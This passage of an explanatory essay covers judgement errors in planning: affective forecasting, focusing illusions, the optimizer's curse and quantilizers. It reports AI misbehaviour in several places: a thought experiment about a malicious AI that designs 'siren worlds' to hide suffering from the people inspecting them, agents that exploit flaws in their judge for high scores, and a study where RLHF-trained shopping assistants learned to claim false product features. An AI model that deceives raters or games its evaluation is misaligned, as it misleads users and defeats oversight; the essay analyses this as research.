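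In a well-known survey, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, as if students had rated their love lives instead of their happiness. But Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, ran a similar experiment about relationships with thousands of people and found that the order of the questions made little difference.

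Attribute substitution is hard to test as a general theory, because it doesn't specify in advance which easier question someone will answer. After seeing an error, a researcher can nearly always think of an easier question that the error would have answered correctly. The idea is more useful when independent evidence shows which question people are answering.

### Going by how the picture feels

People can nearly always answer the easy question "How do I feel when I imagine this?" The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call relying on the answer the affect heuristic. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risks, although the text hadn't mentioned risks. They apparently came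 to like the technology more and then judged both its risks and its benefits by how much they liked it.

Rating an imagined outcome by how it feels can be a sensible shortcut. Feelings partly reflect how similar things turned out before, much like the average past reward that Sezener's planner uses at the edge of its search tree. But people are reacting now to an image that usually shows one moment, while the plan may affect them for decades.

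Researchers can check how well people predict their feelings by asking them how they will feel and later measuring how they do feel. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) divides these predictions into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last.

People are good at predicting whether an event will make them feel good or bad. In a simulated dating game, students competed for a hypothetical date, and everyone who predicted their mood expected to feel better after winning than after losing. They were right on average, but they overestimated how good or bad they would feel.

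People usually predict correctly which emotion they will feel, though complicated social situations can mislead them. Woodzicka and LaFrance described a job interview to women and asked how they would react to a set of sexually harassing questions. Most expected to be angry and few expected to be afraid. When other women faced the same questions in what they believed was a real interview, the main reaction was fear, and relatively few reported anger.

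When people predict their feelings, they most often misjudge how strong those feelings will be and how long they will last. College football fans, for example, overestimated how happy they would be the day after their team won. Wilson and Gilbert call this tendency to overestimate an event's lasting effect on one's feelings the impact bias. Their examples include romantic breakups, electoral defeats, failed diets and HIV test results. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a later review, also concludes that people are good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but bad at predicting how intensely they will feel it.

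Like an error in any other heuristic score, the bias leads to a bad choice only if it inflates one option more than another. This can easily happen if some feelings fade faster than others.

Suppose someone must choose between a promotion and a shorter commute. The promotion will raise their mood by 2 points on a ten-point scale, but this effect will halve every six months. The shorter commute will raise their mood by only half a point, but the improvement will last. Over five years, the promotion adds up to 1.4 point-years of better mood and the commute to 2.5. If they think the promotion's effect will take two years to halve, they will expect 4.8 point-years from it and choose the wrong option, even though they predicted both initial feelings perfectly.

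### Is the overestimate real?

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that much of the impact bias comes from the way researchers usually measure it. A researcher asks people how they will feel in general after some event, such as an election, and people take this to mean how they will feel *about* the election. Weeks later the researcher asks how they feel in general, without mentioning the election, so they answer a different question from the one they answered before.

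Levine and colleagues asked people to predict, and later report, how they felt about an event and how they felt in general. They did this once for an election result and once for an exam grade. People accurately predicted their feelings about the event but overestimated their feelings in general. Most of them had misunderstood the general question in the way the researchers suspected, and clearer wording reduced the overestimate.

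Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013). They criticised the new studies and how Levine and colleagues had selected and classified earlier ones, and argued that the bias remains when the questions are clear.

Both sides accept that people's predictions of their general mood are too extreme, but they disagree about how much of this comes from misunderstanding the question. General mood matters more to someone choosing a plan. A person who moves to Spain will spend only a small part of each day having feelings about Spain. If they ask themselves how happy they will be there but answer how they will feel about being there, they make the mistake that Kahneman and Frederick describe. So the misreading that Levine and colleagues found may be a cause of the bias as much as a reason to doubt it. However, people who misread a survey question don't necessarily misread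 their own question when they make a real decision.

A version of the dating game offers some evidence that doesn't depend on rating scales. The researchers offered participants what they described as a mood-enhancing herbal drug. People asked to imagine they had lost chose a significantly higher dose than people who actually had. Wilson and Gilbert take this as a sign that exaggerated forecasts influence what people do. But this was a small decision about an imaginary date, and people may be more careful with large decisions.

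### Attending to what differs

Even someone who predicts every feeling correctly has to combine them into one rating, and may give some of them far too much weight. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman asked large samples of students in the Midwest and southern California to rate either their own life satisfaction or that of a student like them in one of the two regions.

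Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives. But those who rated somebody else expected Californians to be happier, regardless of where they lived themselves. They considered climate more important for a person in the other region than for one in their own. They expected Californians to be more satisfied with their climate and cultural opportunities, which accounted for the difference in expected happiness.

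People tend to give too much weight to whatever has their attention, which Schkade and Kahneman call a focusing illusion. A question that compares the Midwest with California draws attention to the weather, but someone who already lives in California spends most of the day thinking about other things.

The experiment is limited as evidence about plans because nobody moved and the students were judging other people. Equal satisfaction in the two regions also doesn't mean that a particular person would gain nothing by moving, since some people care about sunshine more than others and may already have moved to get it.

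Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found a better test in 2003 at a university that assigns students to residential houses by lottery. The lottery let them separate the effect of the house from the effect of the person, which would have been impossible if students who loved old buildings could have chosen to live in them.

Before the draw, students predicted how happy they would be in each house. They expected to be much happier in the desirable houses than in the undesirable ones. Students assigned to desirable and undesirable houses later reported nearly the same happiness.

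The Harvard Crimson (2010) reports that when researchers asked Harvard first-years directly what would most affect their happiness in a house, the students put social life, community and relationships with roommates first. Yet just before the assignments came out, they gave much more weight to the houses' physical features. The buildings varied a lot, while social life varied little, partly because students could enter the lottery with their friends and live with them wherever they were assigned.

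In a second experiment, Dunn and colleagues found that the mistake arose partly because students concentrated on what distinguished the houses and neglected what they had in common. An invented example with happiness on a seven-point scale shows what this does to the predictions:

| | Handsome house | Drab house | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Building | 7 | 2 | 5 |
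| Happiness if social life counts for 80% | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Prediction if social life counts for 30% | 6.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The student expects too much of the handsome house and too little of the drab one, but still ranks them correctly. A feature that two options share doesn't affect which is better, so an agent with limited computation can save effort by ignoring it when comparing them.

People can make bad trades when they misjudge how much a better house is worth to them. Suppose a student expects a handsome house to raise their happiness by 3.5 points, when it would raise it by only 1. If they could get the house by working longer hours, which would lower their happiness by 2 points, they would agree, expecting to end up 1.5 points better off. They would actually end up 1 point worse off. People make the same mistake when two options differ in two ways and only one difference is easy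 to picture. For example, someone choosing between two cities might compare the weather and forget that all their friends live in one of them.

Dunn's students had no decision to make, so their mistake had no choice loss, but people who buy a home choose to do so and often pay for it for decades. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) uses a survey that follows the same people over many years to compare how satisfied home buyers expected to be with their lives in five years with how satisfied they were five years later.

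Home buyers became more satisfied after they moved in, but they overestimated how much of the gain would last. The overestimate came mainly from people whose main goals were money and success. People who cared more about family and friends forecast more accurately.

Buying may still have been the right choice, since the buyers' satisfaction rose and even a smaller gain than they expected may have been worth the price. They may also have been too hopeful about the next five years for reasons unrelated to their houses. The housing lottery is cleaner evidence of the error, but the home buyers are better evidence that people still make it when they have a lot at stake and plenty of time to think.

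### Thinking of distant events in general terms

A person's picture of an outcome may also change with distance. Trope and Liberman (2010) argued in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* that people think more abstractly about things further from their direct experience. Their definition of distance includes time, space, how different another person is from oneself, and how unlikely an event is. A year before a wedding, a guest might think about celebrating the couple's love, and the day before, about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

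If that is right, plans with attractive aims and unpleasant details should look most appealing when they are far in the future. A person might agree in January to organise a November conference because it will bring people together, and not think about the catering until October.

Wilson and Gilbert describe a finding from Liberman, Sagristano and Trope. When people imagined a good day tomorrow, they included some bad parts, such as a chemistry test, but when they imagined one a year away, they described almost nothing but pleasant events.

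The most widely used measure of abstract thinking in this research is a questionnaire, the Behavior Identification Form. It lists ordinary actions and offers two descriptions of each, a concrete one about how people do it and an abstract one about why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". In an experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 people imagined doing 19 of these actions either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, and the averages of the two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations.

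In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated this experiment and a similar one about distance in space, and designed two more for the other kinds of distance. Seventy-eight laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions.

| Kind of distance | People | Original effect size | New effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
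| Space | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Difference from oneself | 2,926 | no original study | −0.27 |
| Unlikelihood | 2,936 | no original study | 0.03 |

Only the result for time supported the theory, and only weakly. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had imagined next year would have the higher score about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% in the original experiment.

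Participants described people unlike themselves less abstractly than people like themselves, the opposite of the prediction, because of a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering, and participants described people similar to themselves more favourably. After Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the effect of similarity disappeared and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

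Earlier experiments were far too small to detect an effect of 0.08. A study needs about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and half of the earlier experiments had 70 or fewer. When journals mainly publish positive results from small studies, the published effects are much too large on average.

Other recent work has found similar results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes a project that repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with two and a half times as many participants as the originals, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10.

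Defenders of the theory responded to the 78-laboratory project in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants weren't paying attention or weren't native speakers of the study's language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They also reanalyzed some of the data and ran a new experiment, and both show an effect of time.

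Inattention can't explain much of the difference. About 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions, but the effect of time was still 0.08 without them. The questionnaire can also detect abstract thinking. In an earlier test, Calderon and colleagues directly told people to think abstractly or concretely, and the effect size was 1.42.

The objection that the instructions were too weak is more convincing. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had 485 students in California enter the date they were to think about, then spend a full minute imagining their lives on that day. Those who imagined a day one year away chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the next day. The effect size was 0.28, well below the original but more than three times the figure from the 78 laboratories.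 However, they also list an unpublished study of 897 people that found a small effect in the opposite direction.

Distance in time probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, at least when they try hard to imagine the future. This effect is too small to explain why people so often misjudge distant outcomes.

The questionnaire is also a poor test of the part of the theory that matters most for planning. People know as much about how they will lock a door next year as about how they will lock it tomorrow. They know much less about what a job in another country will involve, so they would have to leave out details even if distance had no effect on how they think. Leaving out details can be reasonable, since the purpose of a wedding is less likely to change in a year than the hotel is. Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent does something similar when it moves an unreliable signal towards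 the average for events of that kind. An agent makes an avoidable mistake only if it assumes the missing details are pleasant, as people did when they imagined a good day a year away. That finding comes from the same research programme as the effects that shrank, so it needs its own large replication.

### What people would choose and what would make them happy

Most of these studies compare people's predictions with how happy or satisfied they turn out to be. That is a fair test of the predictions if people say they are predicting happiness, but it doesn't fairly test their choices unless happiness is all they want.

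In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave students, people in a doctor's waiting room and a national telephone sample a series of imaginary decisions. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. For each decision, people said which option would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

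The option people said they would choose matched the one they thought would make them happier 83% of the time, so predicted happiness is a good guide to choice. But agreement varied widely between decisions, and the disagreements were systematic. In the example about jobs, more people said they would choose the higher salary than thought it would make them happier.

Poor foresight can't explain this gap, because the same person answered both questions with the same picture of the two jobs in mind. If they overestimated the pleasure of a large salary, they would have done so in both answers. The impact bias and the focusing illusion can make someone misjudge which job would make them happier, but they don't by themselves lead anyone to choose the job they expect to be less happy in.

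Benjamin and colleagues also asked people how each option would affect other parts of life. Among people who made the same prediction about their own happiness, choices still depended on which option they expected to bring a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status.

Suppose someone weights happiness at 60% and purpose at 40%. An office job would give them 7 points of happiness and 5 of purpose, and being a rural doctor would give them 6 and 9. By their underlying values, the office job is worth 6.2 and the medical job 7.2, so they become a doctor. A researcher who measured only happiness would record a loss of 1 point, but the choice loss is zero.

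Not every disagreement reflects a value of this kind. All the decisions were imaginary, so some people may have given the answer that sounded more responsible. Others may follow a rule that usually works for them, such as "take the better-paid job", without reconsidering it when the job would leave them short of sleep. Some may want money for its own sake.

Some of these people would choose differently from one another if they had a complete and correct account of both jobs. A parent who would take the higher salary to pay for their children's education would probably still take it after reading exactly how tired they would be. Someone who was only following the rule might change their mind. The survey could not distinguish them, because both would have said that they expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the money.

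## How picking the best-scoring plan picks out scoring errors

Someone who reads about a hundred jobs and takes the one they expect to like most has probably overrated it, even if they don't overrate jobs in general. The job they choose usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because they made a mistake in its favour.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that any agent that ranks plans by uncertain estimates and takes the top one tends to choose a plan whose score is too high. The agent's disappointment is that score minus the plan's true value.

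### Why the top score is too high

A score is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. Even if every score is unbiased, the top score is too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Write s for a plan's score and v for its true value. Let c be the plan the agent chooses and b the plan that is truly best. Then:

s_c − v_c ≥ s_c − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b

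The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c scored at least as high as b. The last expression is the error in b's score. Scoring errors don't affect which plan is truly best, so this error averages zero. The agent's disappointment is at least as large as this error, so its average is at least zero, and in practice that average is nearly always positive.

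The size of the effect is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same standard deviation. The average overestimate is then:

| Plans scored | Overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Scoring 1,000 plans instead of 10 takes a hundred times as much work but only about doubles the overestimate. However, a search tree with ten options at each step reaches 1,000 plans after only three steps. This may be why Luštrek and Bulitko's pathfinding agent sometimes did worse with deeper search, as they suspected.

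Researchers run into the same problem when they use a model to design a policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, discuss a popular way of evaluating policies, in which researchers fit a model to past data and use it to predict what would have happened under a different policy. Their case study is matching refugees to places to live. If the researchers pick the policy that looks best in the model and then quote the model's prediction as its benefit, they will tend to promise too much. (The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.)

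An agent can check the winning plan's score by scoring the plan again with new data. The second score is right on average, because the agent didn't use it to choose the plan.

### Disappointment and choice loss

An agent can be very disappointed by the plan it picks even when no other plan would have been better. When ten plans are equally good, the agent overrates the one it picks by 1.54 standard deviations of scoring error on average, but its choice loss is zero.

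Smith and Winkler also looked at three plans with evenly spaced true values and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1. The choice losses in the last column follow from the same assumptions.

| Gap between neighbouring plans | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best plan | Average choice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
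| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

As the difference in value between the plans grows, disappointment falls steadily, but choice loss rises before it falls. The agent often picks the wrong plan when the plans are nearly equal, but it loses little by doing so. With a larger difference, the agent loses more by picking the wrong plan, but it rarely does so once the difference is large enough.

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the original paper. The original gave only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a mistake in the simulation. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

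Disappointment leads to choice loss when the agent can also choose to do nothing. Suppose each of the ten equally good plans is worth nothing and takes 1 unit of resources to carry out. The top score will average 1.54, which is more than 1, so the agent will usually carry out the plan and lose 1. Someone buying the house that looks best to them can overpay for the same reason.

### Errors that are shared, uneven or occasionally huge

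Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good plans. The agent is equally likely to score each plan too high or too low, always by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the agent then chooses an overrated plan. If the errors always match, both scores are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the overestimate averages zero.

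Plans for developing one oil field may all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. An error in that estimate changes all their scores together and may not change their ranking. But it can still lead to the wrong decision about whether to drill, since the value of not drilling doesn't depend on the oil.

When some plans are scored less reliably than others, the less reliably scored plans tend to come top. Suppose an agent scores five near plans with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and five far plans with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. If all ten plans are equally good, a far plan will come top about nine times in ten. So an agent that doesn't correct its scores for this will favor plans whose payoffs are distant and hard to predict. Gabaix and Laibson's agent looks impatient because it corrects for poor foresight. Without that correction, the same agent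 can look recklessly ambitious about the distant future.

Rare, very large errors do more damage. Suppose the plans' true values and the ordinary scoring errors each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the agent also makes a blunder in 1% of its scores, and each blunder is equally likely to add or subtract 20. Its errors still average zero.

| Plans scored | True value of the best plan | True value of the chosen plan, without blunders | True value of the chosen plan, with blunders |
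|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Without blunders, the agent does better the more plans it scores, although the top score rises faster, from 2.2 to 4.6. With blunders, it does worse with 1,000 plans than with 10. The chance that at least one plan has a blunder in its favour is about 5% with 10 plans, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000, and any such plan will outscore every plan without one. So whether a wider search helps depends on how the largest errors compare with the largest real differences in value.

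### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as a noisy measurement and shrink it towards the average for plans of that kind, as Gabaix and Laibson's agent does. Suppose plans are worth 0 on average, with a variance of 1, and an agent has one near plan and one far plan:

| | Near plan | Far plan |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | 3 |
| Variance of the scoring error | 0.25 | 4 |
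| Weight on the score | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 |
| Corrected score | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The far plan scored twice as high as the near one, but the near plan is the better choice. An agent that chose by the original scores would get 0.6 less on average than if it chose the near plan.

If the agent has the right averages and variances, the correction completely removes the average disappointment. A corrected score of 1.2 means that plans with this score and this much noise are worth 1.2 on average, and that remains true when the plan comes top. But the correction changes the choice only if it adjusts some plans' scores differently from others. In the example with 1,000 plans and no blunders, it would halve every score, so the agent would choose the same plan but expect 2.3 from it instead of 4.6.

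Ben-Haim asks where an agent is supposed to get these probabilities, which can change which plan it should choose. If far plans are worth 1 on average instead of 0, the far plan's corrected score rises to 1.4 and it becomes the better choice again. An agent could estimate the probabilities from how similar plans turned out. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper the blogger co-wrote that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and, like theirs, used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

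A track record helps less with rare blunders, because the agent may never have seen one. If it assumes that all its errors are ordinary in size, it will shrink a score of 20 to 10, which is still higher than its estimate for any other plan. An agent that knew about the blunders would recognize the score as a blunder and estimate the plan's value at about 0.

### Searching every possible future

The "siren worlds" thought experiment is an extreme case of searching for the best-scoring plan. A malicious AI designs future worlds and shows them to people, who choose one for it to create. The AI can't lie about how it will create that world, but it decides which worlds to show. A whole future is far too large for anyone to inspect, so the AI can design one that looks irresistible wherever people are likely to look and is full of suffering everywhere else.

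The same problem can arise without an AI. If such a world is possible, it is in the set of all possible worlds, so people who searched that whole set for the most attractive future would come across it even though nobody had designed it to fool them.

Good worlds might still outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs both the suffering and some means of hiding it. The second part of the argument is therefore about "marketing worlds", which score as high as possible with the people inspecting them but needn't hide anything terrible. Making a world look as good as possible leaves fewer resources for making it good. For example, its people might spend all day announcing that they are happy in case somebody is checking, which people in a happy society don't do.

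The suggested remedy is to search less. People could set a standard, as Simon's satisficer does, and take the first world that meets it. Or they could consider only futures reachable through a limited set of real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, few enough that a siren world is unlikely to be among them unless someone is using those decisions to produce one.

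One of critics' two main objections to the argument is that searching less doesn't change the proportion of bad worlds. If one in a thousand acceptable-looking worlds is a siren world, the first one found has a one in a thousand chance of being a siren world, however many others there are. That is correct for someone who takes the first acceptable world, but not for someone who takes the highest-scoring one, because a single siren world is enough to outscore all the good ones. Suppose one world in 10^100 is good and one in 10^120 is a siren world. A search of 10^102 random worlds will find about a hundred good ones and almost certainly no siren worlds, while a search of 10^125 will find about 100,000 siren worlds and choose one of them.

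The other objection is that the best-looking world may not be the best one. But if how good an acceptable world looks had nothing to do with how good it is, choosing the best-looking one would be no worse on average than choosing at random.

This objection identifies the weakest step. The optimizer's curse implies that the winning plan is overrated, not that it is bad. Even the agent whose scores for 1,000 plans included blunders got 0.8, when a random plan would have been worth 0. To show that the most attractive future is likely to be terrible, defenders must also show that, among the highest-scoring plans, making a future look better makes it worse. This is plausible where a world's resources can go either to looking good or to being good, but they argue for it mainly by analogy. The case for limiting the search is stronger, because it only requires that some errors are much larger than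 the real differences between plans.

### Wanting a high score

Some AI safety researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent whose goal is to find plans that score highly. They illustrate this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard.

At first the children behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher, so the child works less and spends more time at the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her judgement, until he discovers that a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of ten million. The first child may also misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that he will misjudge.

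The researchers don't object to scoring in general. A person who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a score to find something fun. They would be making the mistake only if their goal were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, whether or not it was. The researchers also distinguish this mistake from using ratings to train an agent, which may leave the agent with a goal other than getting high ratings.

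Their opponents agree that a powerful search for high scores will find errors in the scoring. Most of their replies dispute whether the alternative is any safer:

- **The error may be in the goal.** Whoever teaches a child to value hard work may teach him to value difficulty instead, so that he takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. An AI that learns to make diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds, because its trainers once rewarded it for a picture by mistake.
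- **The scoring doesn't have to be perfect.** It only has to be good enough that the agent can't find a flaw to exploit. The judge could see all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and could refuse any plan that would make the agent much cleverer without improving the judge too.
- **Considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself.** Something has to choose which plans to consider, and that process could have the wrong aim.

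Another reply is that the objection only applies to simple, fixed scoring rules. If a programmer wants diamonds, either the AI or the judge may misunderstand what a diamond is, and in both cases the programmer gets something they didn't want. An AI with the wrong idea of a diamond has no internal conflict, but it still conflicts with the programmer. After further discussion, the main proponent of the objection attributed much of this disagreement to unclear writing.

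The two sides are partly answering different questions. The proponents are right about what happens when an agent discovers an error in its scores. An agent that wants to make diamonds will correct the error, since acting on it would mean fewer diamonds, while an agent that wants a high score will use it. The same difference separates a person who misjudged plan B and switches when they learn the facts from one who knows all the facts and still wants plan A.

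But an agent can select errors without wanting them. The first child would still overrate the best of 1,000 study plans, because the curse comes from picking the highest-scoring plan, whatever his motive. Wanting the right thing only helps him with errors he can recognize. The opponents are also right that an agent that sincerely pursues the wrong goal is no use to its designer, and neither side has shown which mistake is easier to avoid. The proponents think there is about a 95% chance that nobody will train a judge that can withstand an agent as clever as the judge itself, but that is a personal estimate.

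### When a plan can influence its own score

In the optimizer's curse, errors arise by chance and the agent selects the ones that favour a plan. A salesperson can make the problem worse by creating errors in the customer's judgment. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in AI assistants.

Developers often train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. When the answer is advice, its rating depends on what the rater predicts will happen if somebody follows it. The model can earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic about the advice it gives.

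Liang and colleagues trained small models as shopping assistants. Each case had three products and a customer who needed a particular feature, such as an 8K television screen. The assistant could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings used for training. In the standard version, it rated the conversation immediately. In the hindsight version, it first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer finding out whether the television had an 8K screen.

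The researchers scored each result as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With one training method, the assistant that learned from immediate ratings ended at −0.71, although the simulated customers nearly always gave it top marks, and the one that learned from hindsight ended at +0.18. Training on immediate ratings had taught the assistant to claim that products had features they lacked.

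They then tested another pair of assistants on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. Someone comparing the assistants by the first row alone would have chosen the worse one.

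Hindsight helps because the assistant's sales talk can't change the simulated outcome. An inaccurate simulation adds errors, but the assistant can't bias them in its own favour. When the researchers simulated the outcomes with the small assistant's own model, the result fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

The experiment made honesty unusually easy to reward. Customers giving an immediate rating couldn't check the assistant's claims first, while those in the hindsight version learned the one fact they most needed. Showing customers the product's features before they rated the conversation might have worked just as well. The models were also small and are now old, so we can infer little about current assistants from the percentages. The study is good evidence that training on predicted consequences can teach a model to distort the predictions, but weaker evidence about how often this happens when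 raters can check what they read.

Hindsight also covers only a limited period. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees outcomes for N steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the comparison between two answers can still be wrong by as much as γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is about 11 after ten steps, and a whole future is worth at most 20. A buyer will notice within a day that a television lacks the right screen, but the effects of bad career advice may take decades to appear.

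### Pessimism, smaller searches and random choice

An agent that doesn't trust its estimates of the average plan can't shrink its scores reliably, but it can make them pessimistic, for example by subtracting a multiple of each score's standard deviation. The near plan scored 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the far plan scored 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations, the near plan falls to 0.5 and the far plan to −1, so it chooses the near plan. If it subtracts half a standard deviation, the scores fall to 1.25 and 2, so it chooses the far plan.

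Ben-Haim's version starts from the least the agent is willing to accept, and picks the plan whose score could be most wrong without the result falling below that level. The agent divides the margin between the score and the minimum by the size of the likely error:

| Minimum acceptable value | Near plan's margin | Far plan's margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | Near |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Either |
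| 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | Far |

An agent with modest needs takes the safe plan, and one with high needs has to gamble. This makes sense for a firm that must earn a certain amount to repay a loan. In both versions, the agent has to know roughly how large its errors are, and it will reject some excellent plans because it is unsure about them. If it never tries such plans, it won't learn how good they are. Blunders are still a problem, because a score that is 20 too high will still be too high after a deduction of one or two standard deviations.

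Searching fewer plans protects an agent against blunders even if it can't recognize them. In the earlier example, an agent that made blunders did slightly better with 100 plans than with 1,000. Without blunders, though, searching only 100 would have lowered the value of its choice from 2.3 to 1.8, so an agent can't tell how many plans to search unless it knows how often it blunders.

A different approach is to score many plans but not insist on the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a proposal of this kind by the researcher Jessica Taylor. She was concerned about agents whose goals leave out something that people care about, such as one that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid crashing it. Her alternative is the quantilizer, which chooses in three steps:

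1. Start with a source of fairly safe plans, such as the plans that people normally make in this situation.
2. Rank these plans by score and keep the top fraction q.
3. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to how often it comes up in the original source.

If a plan comes up with probability D in the original source, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most D/q. This limits every kind of harm, including kinds that the score leaves out:

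expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the original source

Suppose one ordinary trading plan in a million would crash the market. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will crash it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, even if every dangerous plan has a very high score. An agent that always takes the top-scoring plan is certain to choose a dangerous one if it scores highest.

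The earlier example also gives an idea of the price. Suppose the agent scores 1,000 plans and picks at random from the top 100:

| | Takes the top-scoring plan | Picks from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Without blunders | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| With blunders | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The quantilizer loses nearly half the value when the scores are reliable, but does better than the agent that takes the top score when they aren't. About five of its top 100 plans will be there because of scoring blunders, so it has only about a 5% chance of picking one of those. A smaller q would bring it closer to the other agent in both potential gain and risk.

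Simon proposed satisficing to save effort, but it also gives an agent the same protection from its largest scoring errors if the agent looks at plans in random order. When a fraction q of the plans would meet the agent's standard, taking the first acceptable one amounts to picking at random from the top q. The agent doesn't have to rank the plans, and it can stop after examining an average of 1/q plans.

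The guarantee depends on the original source of plans. If one ordinary plan in ten is disastrous, a quantilizer with a q of one tenth may choose a disaster every time. The source also has to contain enough good plans, so the method is least useful for problems that nobody has come close to solving.

The limit also weakens quickly if the agent picks each step separately. Picking this way can make a harmful choice up to 1/q times as likely at each step, so a harmful sequence of n steps can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely. If q is one tenth and there are ten steps, that is up to ten billion times as likely. An agent can keep the original limit by drawing a whole plan at once and sticking to it, but then it can't replan when something unexpected happens.

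## When the shortcut becomes a goal of its own

A proxy goal is something an agent first pursues because it tends to lead to what the agent values, and later pursues for its own sake, like a salary that someone first wanted for the comfort it brings. Even a designer who cares only about results may do best by deliberately giving proxy goals to an agent with limited computation.

### Giving a limited agent different goals

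Programmers usually reward a learning agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that they are then using the same reward to evaluate the agent and to guide it, and that these two purposes may need different rewards. A chess program rewarded only for winning has very little to learn from. It might win more games if its programmer also rewarded it for capturing its opponent's queen.

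Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a search for the best internal reward, meaning the one that guides the agent. In Sorg's version, the optimal reward problem is to find:

R* = arg max over R of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

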